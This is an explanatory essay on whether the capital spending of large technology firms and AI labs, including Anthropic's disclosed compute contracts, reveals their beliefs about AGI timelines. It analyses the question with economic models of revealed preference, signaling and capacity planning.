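# What corporate AI spending reveals about beliefs in AGI

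## What does it mean to read a company's beliefs from its spending?

Revealed preference means inferring what people want or believe from what they choose rather than what they say. Economists developed it to study shoppers. Some AI commentators now apply it to a handful of very large companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, data centers and power equipment, and conclude that these companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. Definitions of AGI vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of domains.

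*The biggest bet in history*, a July 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, states that the sums the largest data-center companies have bet on AI show that they "really believe in AGI soon". This inference has two premises. The first is that these companies are spending enormous sums on compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. The second is that a company that did not expect AGI soon would not spend so much. The essay supports the first premise with a total of $2.5 trillion in commitments, but the conclusion also depends on the second, which is much harder to establish.

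### The sums and the spenders

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capex of the five firms that pay for most AI infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. It is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026, or roughly 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

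| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast (Wachter and Wachter) | 2026 guidance, late October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | none for the calendar year |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle |

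The October figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company results. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also puts the four largest firms above $720 billion. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the financial year that ended in May 2026, according to *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese outlet TMTPost reported that Oracle's finance chief expects a net $70 billion the following year (*甲骨文CFO：预计2027财年资本净支出为700亿美元，投资回报具备充分保障*). Adding either Oracle figure brings the five-firm total for 2026 to between $775 billion and $810 billion, a little above the earlier forecast.

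These totals are a rough measure of AI spending. They include Amazon's warehouses. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to AWS, its cloud division. The totals leave out money that companies have promised but not yet paid. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September. The totals can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs. Microsoft's guidance fell by $5 billion between July and October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

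Hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale, do most of the building. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is developing the models, rent capacity from them. Wachter and Wachter base part of their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex on OpenAI and Anthropic's commitments to use seven gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's own chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells to nearly everyone. *The biggest bet in history* leaves Nvidia off its list of bettors and calls it the bookie, because it is paid for each chip whether or not the buyer earns the money back. Lenders and other financiers provide some of the money. Oracle planned in June to raise another $40 billion. A bank that lends to Oracle needs only repayment with interest, which ordinary cloud revenue could cover, so the bank can finance a data center without any opinion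 about AGI.

### From shopping to betting

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping mental states from the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). *Revelation of Preferences* (Laffont, 2018) gives a version of the basic rule, which is that a rational consumer values the bundle of goods she buys above any cheaper bundle. For example, someone who pays $10 for coffee and bread when $8 would have bought tea and bread prefers the coffee. An economist who watches enough purchases at enough different prices can rank the shopper's options without asking her anything, provided she doesn't contradict her earlier choice by taking the tea the next day when she could afford either.

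Most economists did not follow Samuelson in removing mental states from economics, and the debate continues. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, not just redescriptions of behaviour. Companies are hard to fit into either view because they have no minds. "What Amazon believes" can only mean the judgement of the executives and directors who approve its budget.

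A shopper also knows what she is getting for her money, which an investor doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts choosing between two pieces of candy with choosing a course of higher education, which depends on what the chooser expects the education to lead to as well as on how much she values that result. An observer who sees only the choice can't separate her expectations from her values.

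The same spending can imply very different beliefs about AGI, depending on what the company expects to earn without it. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and will earn $50 billion if AGI arrives during its working life and nothing otherwise. If the owner cares only about the average outcome, building makes sense when 50*p* > 10, where *p* is the owner's probability of AGI, so the decision to build implies a *p* above 20%. If ordinary cloud customers would pay $8 billion over the same period in a world without AGI, the condition becomes 50*p* + 8(1 − *p*) > 10, and building makes sense at any *p* above about 5%. If they would pay $11 billion, the owner should build even at *p* = 0. An outsider sees the $10 billion and the decision to build, but has to guess the expected earnings to infer *p*. Wachter and Wachter use a much fuller model to infer expected productivity from capital spending,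 but still have to assume that the last dollar invested breaks even.

People nevertheless have good reason to trust spending over statements. An executive who predicts AGI by 2028 loses little if it fails to arrive, and the prediction may help attract investors and staff in the meantime, whereas a company that invests wrongly loses money. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the combined free cash flow (the cash left after capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. A company that gives up that much cash has a strong motive to be right about whether the investment will pay off, but that is a separate question from whether AGI is coming, which the company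 may not have considered.

### Five beliefs that the same data center could express

An executive who approves a large data center might hold any of these beliefs, or several at once:

1. Demand for compute will grow.
2. Scaling, which means improving AI models by using more compute and data, will keep working.
3. AGI will arrive by some date.
4. AGI will pay: it will bring in enough revenue, early enough, to cover what it cost.
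5. This company will collect the payment, instead of its competitors or its customers.

Growing demand alone can justify a great deal of building. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and Oracle's finance chief said that signed long-term contracts back all of its capital investment. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended a $220 billion budget by forecasting that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in either Amazon's or Alphabet's results that quarter. Executives may tailor what they say to financial analysts, but they justified record capex to shareholders by pointing to cloud customers.

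Confidence in scaling is closer to a belief in AGI than confidence in demand is, but it doesn't imply a timeline. An executive can expect each generation of models to be better than the last, and worth paying for, without having a view on when or whether the improvement will lead to AGI. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* similarly argues that revenue growth so far is also consistent with an investment bubble, or with useful but narrower AI. The commenter adds that only a small minority of professional investors believe in near-term AGI. If so, plenty of the money behind the boom comes from people who would disagree with those who see the spending as a sign that AGI is near.

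An executive can also expect AGI soon without being sure when it will pay off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the clearest example. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about this in a segment titled "If AGI is imminent, why not buy more compute?" Amodei replied that he was confident the technical milestone was achievable soon but less certain when the economic returns would follow, and that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company, as Fortune (2026) reported. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A lab can be right about when a capability will arrive and still go bankrupt waiting for wide deployment. Amodei has some of the shortest timelines in the industry but spends more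 cautiously than the hyperscalers, so ranking executives' timelines by their companies' capital spending would misplace him.

Attempts to infer the probability of AGI from total spending suffer from the same confusion. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5, the investor dcahn imagined a "market-implied AGI probability" that rises with data-center capex, and compared it with a probability drawn from what scientists say. The two were diverging, because several prominent researchers had lengthened their timelines while spending kept climbing. dcahn took this as a sign that the investment was no longer based on the science. But capex also responds to demand, which can rise in a year when AGI seems further off, so the two probabilities can diverge without anyone being irrational.

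### How far should the spending move an observer?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Let the first hypothesis be that a company has short timelines, say that it expects AGI within five years, and the second that it does not. Suppose an observer initially gives the first hypothesis a 30% probability. Suppose also that a company would spend on today's scale with probability 90% if it had short timelines and 60% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 90/60, or 1.5.

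To apply it, the observer converts the 30% into odds (30 to 70, or about 0.43), multiplies by 1.5 to get 0.64, and converts the result back into a probability of 0.64/1.64, or about 39%. Under these illustrative numbers, the largest corporate building programme in history raises the observer's probability by nine percentage points. A ratio of 5 would raise it from 30% to 68%, while a ratio of 1 would leave it at 30% however large the spending. A larger budget is stronger evidence only to the extent that it is harder to explain without short timelines.

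The four largest companies serve the same markets and watch each other's budgets, so their spending decisions are not independent. The observer therefore can't legitimately multiply by 1.5 once for each company, which would also give about 68%. The 39% is a probability about what a company expects, so an observer who wants to know whether AGI is near must also ask how good the company's forecasts are.

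### Investment as an implicit forecast

In a RAND report, under the heading "The Market Weight Signal", Sarma and colleagues class the big technology firms' investment as an implicit forecast, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and extrapolations from compute trends. They take it seriously because of its scale. The largest earlier wave of AI investment was the expert-systems boom of the 1980s, whose most ambitious project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. RAND compares this with an early-2025 figure of more than $300 billion a year, and spending has since more than doubled. Cyc was only one project, but no plausible estimate for the whole boom would close the gap. The firms have far more of what the report calls "skin in the game" than earlier AI enthusiasts did.

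A company's capital spending, unlike a survey or a forecasting site, doesn't give a date for AGI. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and in early 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 2033 for its own, less demanding definition of AGI. RAND asserts that the companies invest "based on expectations of transformative capabilities", but this assumes much of what an observer would want to infer from the spending.

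The report gives three caveats, each a reason why companies might spend without believing in short timelines, or why the spending is weaker evidence than it seems. The first is that the evidence can be circular. The firms that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about timelines, so their spending and their claims don't independently confirm each other. RAND's examples fit this imperfectly, because it names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as the investors but takes its statements about AGI from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two groups are connected largely through contracts. When a lab that expects AGI soon signs up for gigawatts of capacity, the hyperscaler that builds it may only be filling a customer's order.

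The second caveat is that a firm may spend because it fears a rival will get there first. The third is that a few hyperscalers hold a great deal of capital and have few comparably attractive places to put it, so the scale of their spending partly reflects the structure of the market. This third caveat has weakened since RAND wrote, because it applies to companies with spare cash, and in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Companies that spend beyond their current cash flow must expect a substantial return, but that return could still come from ten more years of growth in cloud computing.

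## When is an AI investment a costly signal and when is it cheap talk?

Economists have two standard models of how people reveal what they privately know or believe. In one, people send a costly signal by doing something that wouldn't be worthwhile for anyone who believed otherwise. In the other, they engage in cheap talk, making statements that carry no penalty if false. AI companies do both, sometimes about the same data center.

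Michael Spence set out the first model of costly signaling in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), which explains how a diploma could raise a worker's pay even if the course taught nothing. In the example, an employer can't tell workers who produce 2 from workers who produce 1. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Studying leaves a more productive worker with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without it, but leaves a less productive worker with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Only the more productive workers study, so employers can rely on the diploma. If employers asked for less than 1 unit, everyone would study and the diploma would be uninformative.

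In the model, if education cost both groups the same, no education requirement would separate them, however expensive it was. Likewise, a $200 billion budget signals belief in AGI only if spending it would be a worse deal for a company that doubted AGI than for one that expected it.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982) showed that cheap talk can convey some information, but less of it the further apart the speaker's and listener's interests are. Suppose a company privately holds some probability of AGI within ten years, and investors think any figure from 0 to 100% equally likely. Investors want to act on the company's true figure, while the company wants them to act on one ten points higher. In the model, the most the company can credibly convey is whether its probability is below or above 30%. Investors would not believe anything more precise, because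 the company would exaggerate. They act on the middle of whichever range the company reports, 15% or 65%. A company at exactly 30% wants them to act on 40%, which is halfway between, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Companies below 30% do better with the low message, and companies above it with the high one. If the company wanted investors to act on a figure 25 or more points above its own, they would learn nothing from its statements.

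### A contract that only a believer would sign

A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose such a contract costs 100, and signing it persuades investors of the company's prospects, which saves the company 30 in financing costs. A company that believes in AGI expects to use capacity worth 90 to it, and one that doubts AGI expects to use only 40 worth.

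| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the capacity it expects to use | 90 | 40 |
| Cheaper capital | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of the contract | −100 | −100 |
| Net result | +20 | −30 |
| Net result if an exit clause cuts the loss on the contract to a tenth | +29 | +24 |

Only the believer signs. In general, the contract separates the two when it costs less than the value of the believer's expected use plus the reward for signing, but more than the value of the doubter's expected use plus the same reward. With these numbers, any reward between 10 and 60 would separate them.

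The last row adds an exit clause, which cuts the doubter's loss on the contract itself from 60 to 6. The cheaper capital more than covers that loss, so both companies sign and the likelihood ratio drops to 1. Any clause that cuts the loss to below 30 would also make signing worthwhile for the doubter. Investors who realise this will offer less for a signature, but if half of the signers are believers and the reward falls to 15, the doubter in the last row still nets 9.

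A discount for long commitments can weaken the signal in the same way. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as stating that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year commitments. Suppose the doubter in the example would otherwise rent its 40 units at short notice. If short-term capacity costs over 75% more, those 40 units are worth over 70 to it, and it signs the take-or-pay contract too. When compute is scarce, a long contract can be the cheapest way to meet even modest needs.

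"Believer" here means only a company that expects to fill the capacity, whether it predicts AGI in 2029 or ten years of strong coding assistant sales.

### What backing out costs

AI commitments differ widely in how much a company loses by abandoning them. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure plan with SoftBank and other partners, was at first only an announced total. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report published by KSL, compares Stargate with Anthropic's commitments because the sums are similar, but an announced plan is very different evidence from a signed contract with a minimum payment.

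| Commitment | What backing out costs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Some reputation | Stargate's $500 billion total |
| Letter of intent | Some reputation, and the time and fees already spent on negotiation | A reservation of chips before the parties agree on a contract |
| Cancellable contract | Payments until the exit date, and the cost of moving elsewhere | Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion |
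| Take-or-pay contract | The full minimum, unless the supplier breaches | Anthropic's agreements with three cloud companies, at least $276.2 billion |
| Money spent | Whatever the company can't recover by selling or renting out what it bought | Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 |

A take-or-pay contract is a weaker signal than money already spent because the buyer can still renegotiate or go bankrupt before the payments are due. This order can reverse during a chip shortage, when a company that has bought too many chips can rent them out and may lose less than a company that has committed to ten years of minimum payments. Equipment with many possible users is a weak signal of its owner's beliefs even after the owner has paid for it.

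### Anthropic's obligations

Outsiders usually see only the first row or two of that table, but Anthropic's share offering revealed much more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, appeared on October 26, and amendments followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the November 10 amendment lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute and related infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reported the same figure from the prospectus on the first day of trading.

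At least $276.2 billion of this is take-or-pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) breaks it down into minimums of $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, over periods ending between 2033 and 2036. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's phrase "regardless of actual usage" and explains that Anthropic can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. The minimums have been rising. Google's was $111.1 billion in a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September and $114.5 billion in the October filing.

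That draft also listed $161.2 billion in largely non-cancelable equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom. If the leases are still that size, they and the three cloud minimums total about $437 billion, just under half of the $900.9 billion. The remaining contracts vary in how firmly they bind Anthropic. Zinner warns against treating the sum of the disclosed amounts as money Anthropic owes regardless of use, because either side can cancel some arrangements and others depend on future deliveries. The $900.9 billion excludes a purchase of Google's AI chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic puts at $125 billion to $150 billion.

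Whether Anthropic's cloud contracts show confidence in its growth depends on what the company knew when it signed them. It signed the Amazon agreement in April 2026, after a quarter in which its revenue was about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion at an annual rate. Spread evenly, the Amazon minimum is $11 billion a year, so executives who expected flat sales would have been promising more than half of the company's revenue to one supplier for a decade. By the third quarter, quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The three cloud minimums together, at about $34 billion a year, were half of that, so the contracts now look less risky than they were at signing.

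Anthropic's customer contracts also give it little protection if demand falls. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Anthropic would therefore bear most of the loss from a fall in demand, at least until it ran out of money. A company that doubted it would grow rapidly would have had a strong reason not to commit to minimum cloud spending, so these commitments are good evidence that Anthropic expected rapid growth, though not necessarily AGI.

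At a public event in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic bases its spending commitments on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints, according to EconoTimes. If so, the binding contracts reflect roughly the bottom of the company's range of expectations, and its central forecast is higher. The remark was itself close to cheap talk, because a company that needs investors benefits from sounding prudent. Outsiders can only partly check it against the contracts, since they don't know the forecasts.

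The full $900.9 billion is less than three times as strong a signal as the $276.2 billion, even leaving aside the parts that Anthropic could cancel. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and sold about $79 billion of new shares in November. That totals about $211 billion, less than it owes the three cloud companies alone. Shareholders can lose only what the company has, so once its obligations exceed anything it could pay if growth stopped, another billion adds little to what a doubter would lose.

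### The SpaceX exit clause

Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, on different terms. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg reported the total in its headline, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the next part of the disclosure, which allows either party to end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic was therefore committed to only a few months' payments, not the full amount in the headline.

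The two companies have since enlarged the deal and made it harder to leave. Anthropic's October filing gives a total of up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares both companies' filings and finds that neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. Many reports still mention only the 90 days' notice.

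At $3.1 billion a month from December, Anthropic would owe roughly $12 billion if both agreements ended in early April and $19 billion if both ran to the end of May. The true minimum is between those figures, or 10% to 15% of the headline total. That is close to the result of the exit clause in the worked example, which left the doubter with a tenth of its loss. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion on top of the rent, mostly for duplicate capacity and technical disruption. Even so, a company could sign this contract without much confidence about 2028.

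The clause may also reveal more about SpaceX than about Anthropic. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", and SpaceX told staff at the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models. The clause is therefore probably not a sign of doubt at Anthropic. It still weakens the signal, because it limits what a company with doubts would lose, whichever side asked for it.

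Anthropic seems to pay heavily for short-term compute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, which works out at about $5.03 billion. Anthropic blamed much of its operating loss that quarter on $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute. The figures are so close that SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of that compute. Paying a premium for immediately available chips is evidence that Anthropic had customers waiting or research it didn't want to delay.

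### Signals for an audience and choices made in private

The believer in the worked example would lose 10 on the contract if nobody knew about it. It signs because investors are watching. A company that expected to use capacity worth 110 would sign even in secret, and an observer who later found the contract could still learn from it. Such a private choice is often better evidence than a deliberate signal, because nobody rewards the company for making it and so a doubter has no reason to copy it.

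Anthropic's cloud contracts fall between a costly signal and cheap talk. When it announced the SpaceX deal on its website on May 6, it gave the number of chips and the megawatts but no price, length or exit terms, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A company that wanted to impress the public with its willingness to take risks would have advertised its most binding terms, and Anthropic's became public mainly because securities law required it. But Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering in June, only two months after signing with Amazon in April, so its executives probably knew when they signed that investors would eventually read the contract.

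Suppliers are an audience too, and some reward commitment directly. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in extra financing, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Google offers up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain compute agreements. This financing corresponds to the cheaper capital in the example, but it is worth much less to Anthropic than its face value because the suppliers get shares in return. Anthropic gains only by as much as their terms are better than those other investors would offer, and other investors have been eager to buy. That gain is probably too small to persuade a doubter to commit to a $110 billion minimum.

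Rivals may also be watching. A lab that reserves scarce capacity for years makes it harder for them to catch up, and might sign the contract partly for that reason.

### Why a filing is better evidence than a blog post

Everything known about these contracts comes from statements that could themselves be cheap talk, but the law makes some false statements expensive. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company's directors and underwriters are also liable unless they show that they took reasonable care. Investors who sue over a misleading blog post generally have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that they relied on the post.

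Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that its registration statement had taken effect and that the offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each. Section 11 caps damages at the offering price, which comes to about $81 billion in total. In Spence's terms, a company with $276.2 billion in binding obligations can report that figure at no legal risk, while one that invented it would risk a ruinous lawsuit.

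Liability also covers omissions. The May 6 announcement could be accurate and still leave out the exit clause, but a prospectus that described the SpaceX contract as a $120.5 billion purchase without mentioning the clause would invite a claim. The rules have limits, however, and investors got a summary of the terms instead of the contracts. When the SEC's staff asked SpaceX in May why it hadn't filed the Anthropic agreements, SpaceX replied that its business didn't substantially depend on them, partly because either side could leave without "adverse contractual consequences".

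The threat of a lawsuit makes a filing more reliable about contracts than about expectations. Opinions are hard to prove false. Anthropic, for example, tells prospective shareholders that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", and no event in the next few years could clearly refute that. Forecasts carry more legal risk, because the protection that listed companies have for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings. Companies therefore have good reason to leave a date for AGI out of a prospectus even if their executives have one in mind.

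One passage in Anthropic's filing bears more directly on beliefs about AGI than any of the company's contracts. Rijo reports that the November 2 amendment added a warning, based on internal estimates, that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning appears among the risk factors, where lawyers tend to include too much because investors are more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one. The company also has a motive to exaggerate, since the warning could attract investors who hope for such an acceleration. But a court could compare the warning with the internal estimates it cites, so it deserves more weight than the same words from an executive on a podcast.

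## Can a company's beliefs be separated from its tolerance for risk and its constraints?

Economists call a quantity unidentified when several values of it fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. A company's beliefs about AGI are unidentified when the only data are its investments. An investment's appeal depends on the probability of each outcome multiplied by that outcome's value to the investor, so a company that thinks AGI is unlikely but would profit enormously from it can make the same investment as one that thinks AGI is likely and expects to profit less.

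### Probability times value

In the earlier example, a $10 billion data center that earns $50 billion if AGI arrives and nothing otherwise was worth building at any probability of AGI above 20%. But a dollar may be worth more or less to the owner if AGI arrives. Economists call this state-dependent utility. If a dollar is worth twice as much, perhaps because it can hire AI workers far more productive than human staff, the threshold falls to 11%. If it is worth half as much, perhaps because most goods have become cheap and extra money matters less, the threshold rises to 33%.

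Offering these owners more bets wouldn't reveal which owner is which. An owner who gives AGI a 20% chance and values all dollars alike would rank every possible bet on AGI in the same order as one who gives it a 33% chance and values dollars half as much if AGI arrives. Karni (2008) proves the general result in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*. Every choice stays the same if you multiply the probability of each outcome by any positive number, divide the value of money in that outcome by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

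The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known account of how bets reveal probabilities, gives a single answer only because it assumes that a given payoff is equally valuable in every outcome. Karni points out that no choice could refute this assumption. Savage acknowledged the difficulty in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, quoted in *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023): "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

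Tsakas adapts an example from those letters. A woman's husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think there is a 10% chance that he stays paralysed. But she might enjoy money more if he were well enough to share it. If a dollar would be worth three times as much to her in that case, she must think there is a 25% chance that he stays paralysed.

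For a company, it is more reasonable to assume that a dollar is worth the same in most circumstances. The assumption fails near bankruptcy, where the owners can lose the whole business after one more bad year.

Economists who study preferences face a similar difficulty. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, who are either selfish or fair-minded and hold one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer half, but two of those four are selfish and do so only because they expect the other player to reject a smaller offer.

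Economists have usually dealt with this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct and then inferring their preferences from their choices. Commentators who infer beliefs about AGI from capex do the reverse, assuming that companies maximise expected profit and then inferring what they expect. Choices alone can't test either assumption, so Manski recommends asking people what probabilities they assign to possible outcomes and combining their answers with data on their choices.

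### How much capacity to build

Tolerance for risk affects how much a company builds as well as whether it builds. Operations researchers study this with the newsvendor model, named after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. The model is also a basis for research on capacity (Van Mieghem and Rudi, 2002, *Newsvendor Networks*).

Suppose a company plans to build *Q* units of compute and is considering one more. Let *Cu* be its loss for each unit too few, mainly the profit on customers it has to turn away. Let *Co* be its loss for each unit too many, which is the unit's cost minus whatever the company can get by putting it to another use. Let *F*(*Q*) be the probability, in the company's own forecast, that demand turns out to be *Q* or less. The extra unit saves *Cu* with probability 1 − *F*(*Q*) and wastes *Co* with probability *F*(*Q*),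 so it is worth adding as long as

*Cu* × (1 − *F*(*Q*)) > *Co* × *F*(*Q*), which is the same as *F*(*Q*) < *Cu*/(*Cu* + *Co*).

The company should therefore build up to the quantile *Cu*/(*Cu* + *Co*) of its forecast. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, Christmas ornaments cost the seller $55 each and sell for $80 before the holiday and $40 afterwards. The seller misses out on $25 of profit for each ornament it is short and loses $15 on each one left over, so it should stock up to the 62.5th percentile of demand (25/40).

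If *Cu* and *Co* are both 1, the company builds enough to meet its median forecast of demand. If overbuilding could bankrupt it, so that *Co* is effectively 9 while *Cu* stays at 1, it builds only to the 10th percentile of its forecast, the level it thinks demand has a 90% chance of exceeding. The table applies this rule to three companies, each of which thinks all levels of demand in its range are equally likely.

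| Company | Forecast demand, gigawatts | *Cu* | *Co* | Builds to its | Capacity, gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 20 | 1 | 1 | median | 10 |
| B | 0 to 20 | 1 | 9 | 10th percentile | 2 |
| C | 0 to 100 | 1 | 9 | 10th percentile | 10 |

A and B have the same forecast, but A builds five times as much. A and C build the same amount, although C expects five times as much demand on average. An observer who judged each company's optimism by how much data center capacity it builds would wrongly conclude that A is more optimistic than B and only as optimistic as C.

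The error can be even larger for beliefs about AGI. Suppose demand in 2029 will be 100 gigawatts if AGI has arrived and 10 if it hasn't. Capacity beyond 10 gigawatts pays off only if AGI has arrived, so a company builds it only if its probability of AGI is above *Co*/(*Cu* + *Co*). That threshold is 50% for a company with A's costs and 90% for one with B's. A company with B's costs that gave AGI an 80% chance would build 10 gigawatts, the same amount it would build if it gave AGI no chance.

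Besides fear of ruin, profit margins and contract terms also move the quantile. If a unit of compute costs *c*, brings in revenue *r* when customers use it and is worthless otherwise, then *Cu* is *r* − *c* and *Co* is *c*. The ratio becomes (*r* − *c*)/*r*, which is the company's gross margin. Given the same forecast, a company with a 60% margin would build to the forecast's 60th percentile and one with a 30% margin to the 30th. An exit clause lowers *Co*, as does any arrangement that shifts part of the loss to someone else.

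### Why Anthropic doesn't buy far more compute

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel pressed Amodei on a real case of this problem. Amodei had a hunch, at about 50/50, that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and he was 90% confident that it would within ten. Yet he had emphasised that Anthropic was buying compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel thought such caution would make sense for someone with "more moderate timelines".

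Amodei replied that trillions of dollars in revenue might not follow for another year or two, or conceivably five, and gave Anthropic as an example. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centers take a year or two to build, Anthropic had to decide well in advance how much compute it would want by then. If it committed to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt and no hedge could prevent that. Revenue could also fall much further short, reaching only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

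In this example the cost of each surplus unit depends on how much the company overbuilds, whereas the newsvendor rule treats it as fixed. A small surplus does little harm, partly because a lab can use unsold capacity to train better models, as Amodei explained later in the interview. But if the bill exceeds revenue, cash and any new investment combined, the owners lose everything. The risk of ruin therefore works more like a ceiling on what a company can safely promise to pay.

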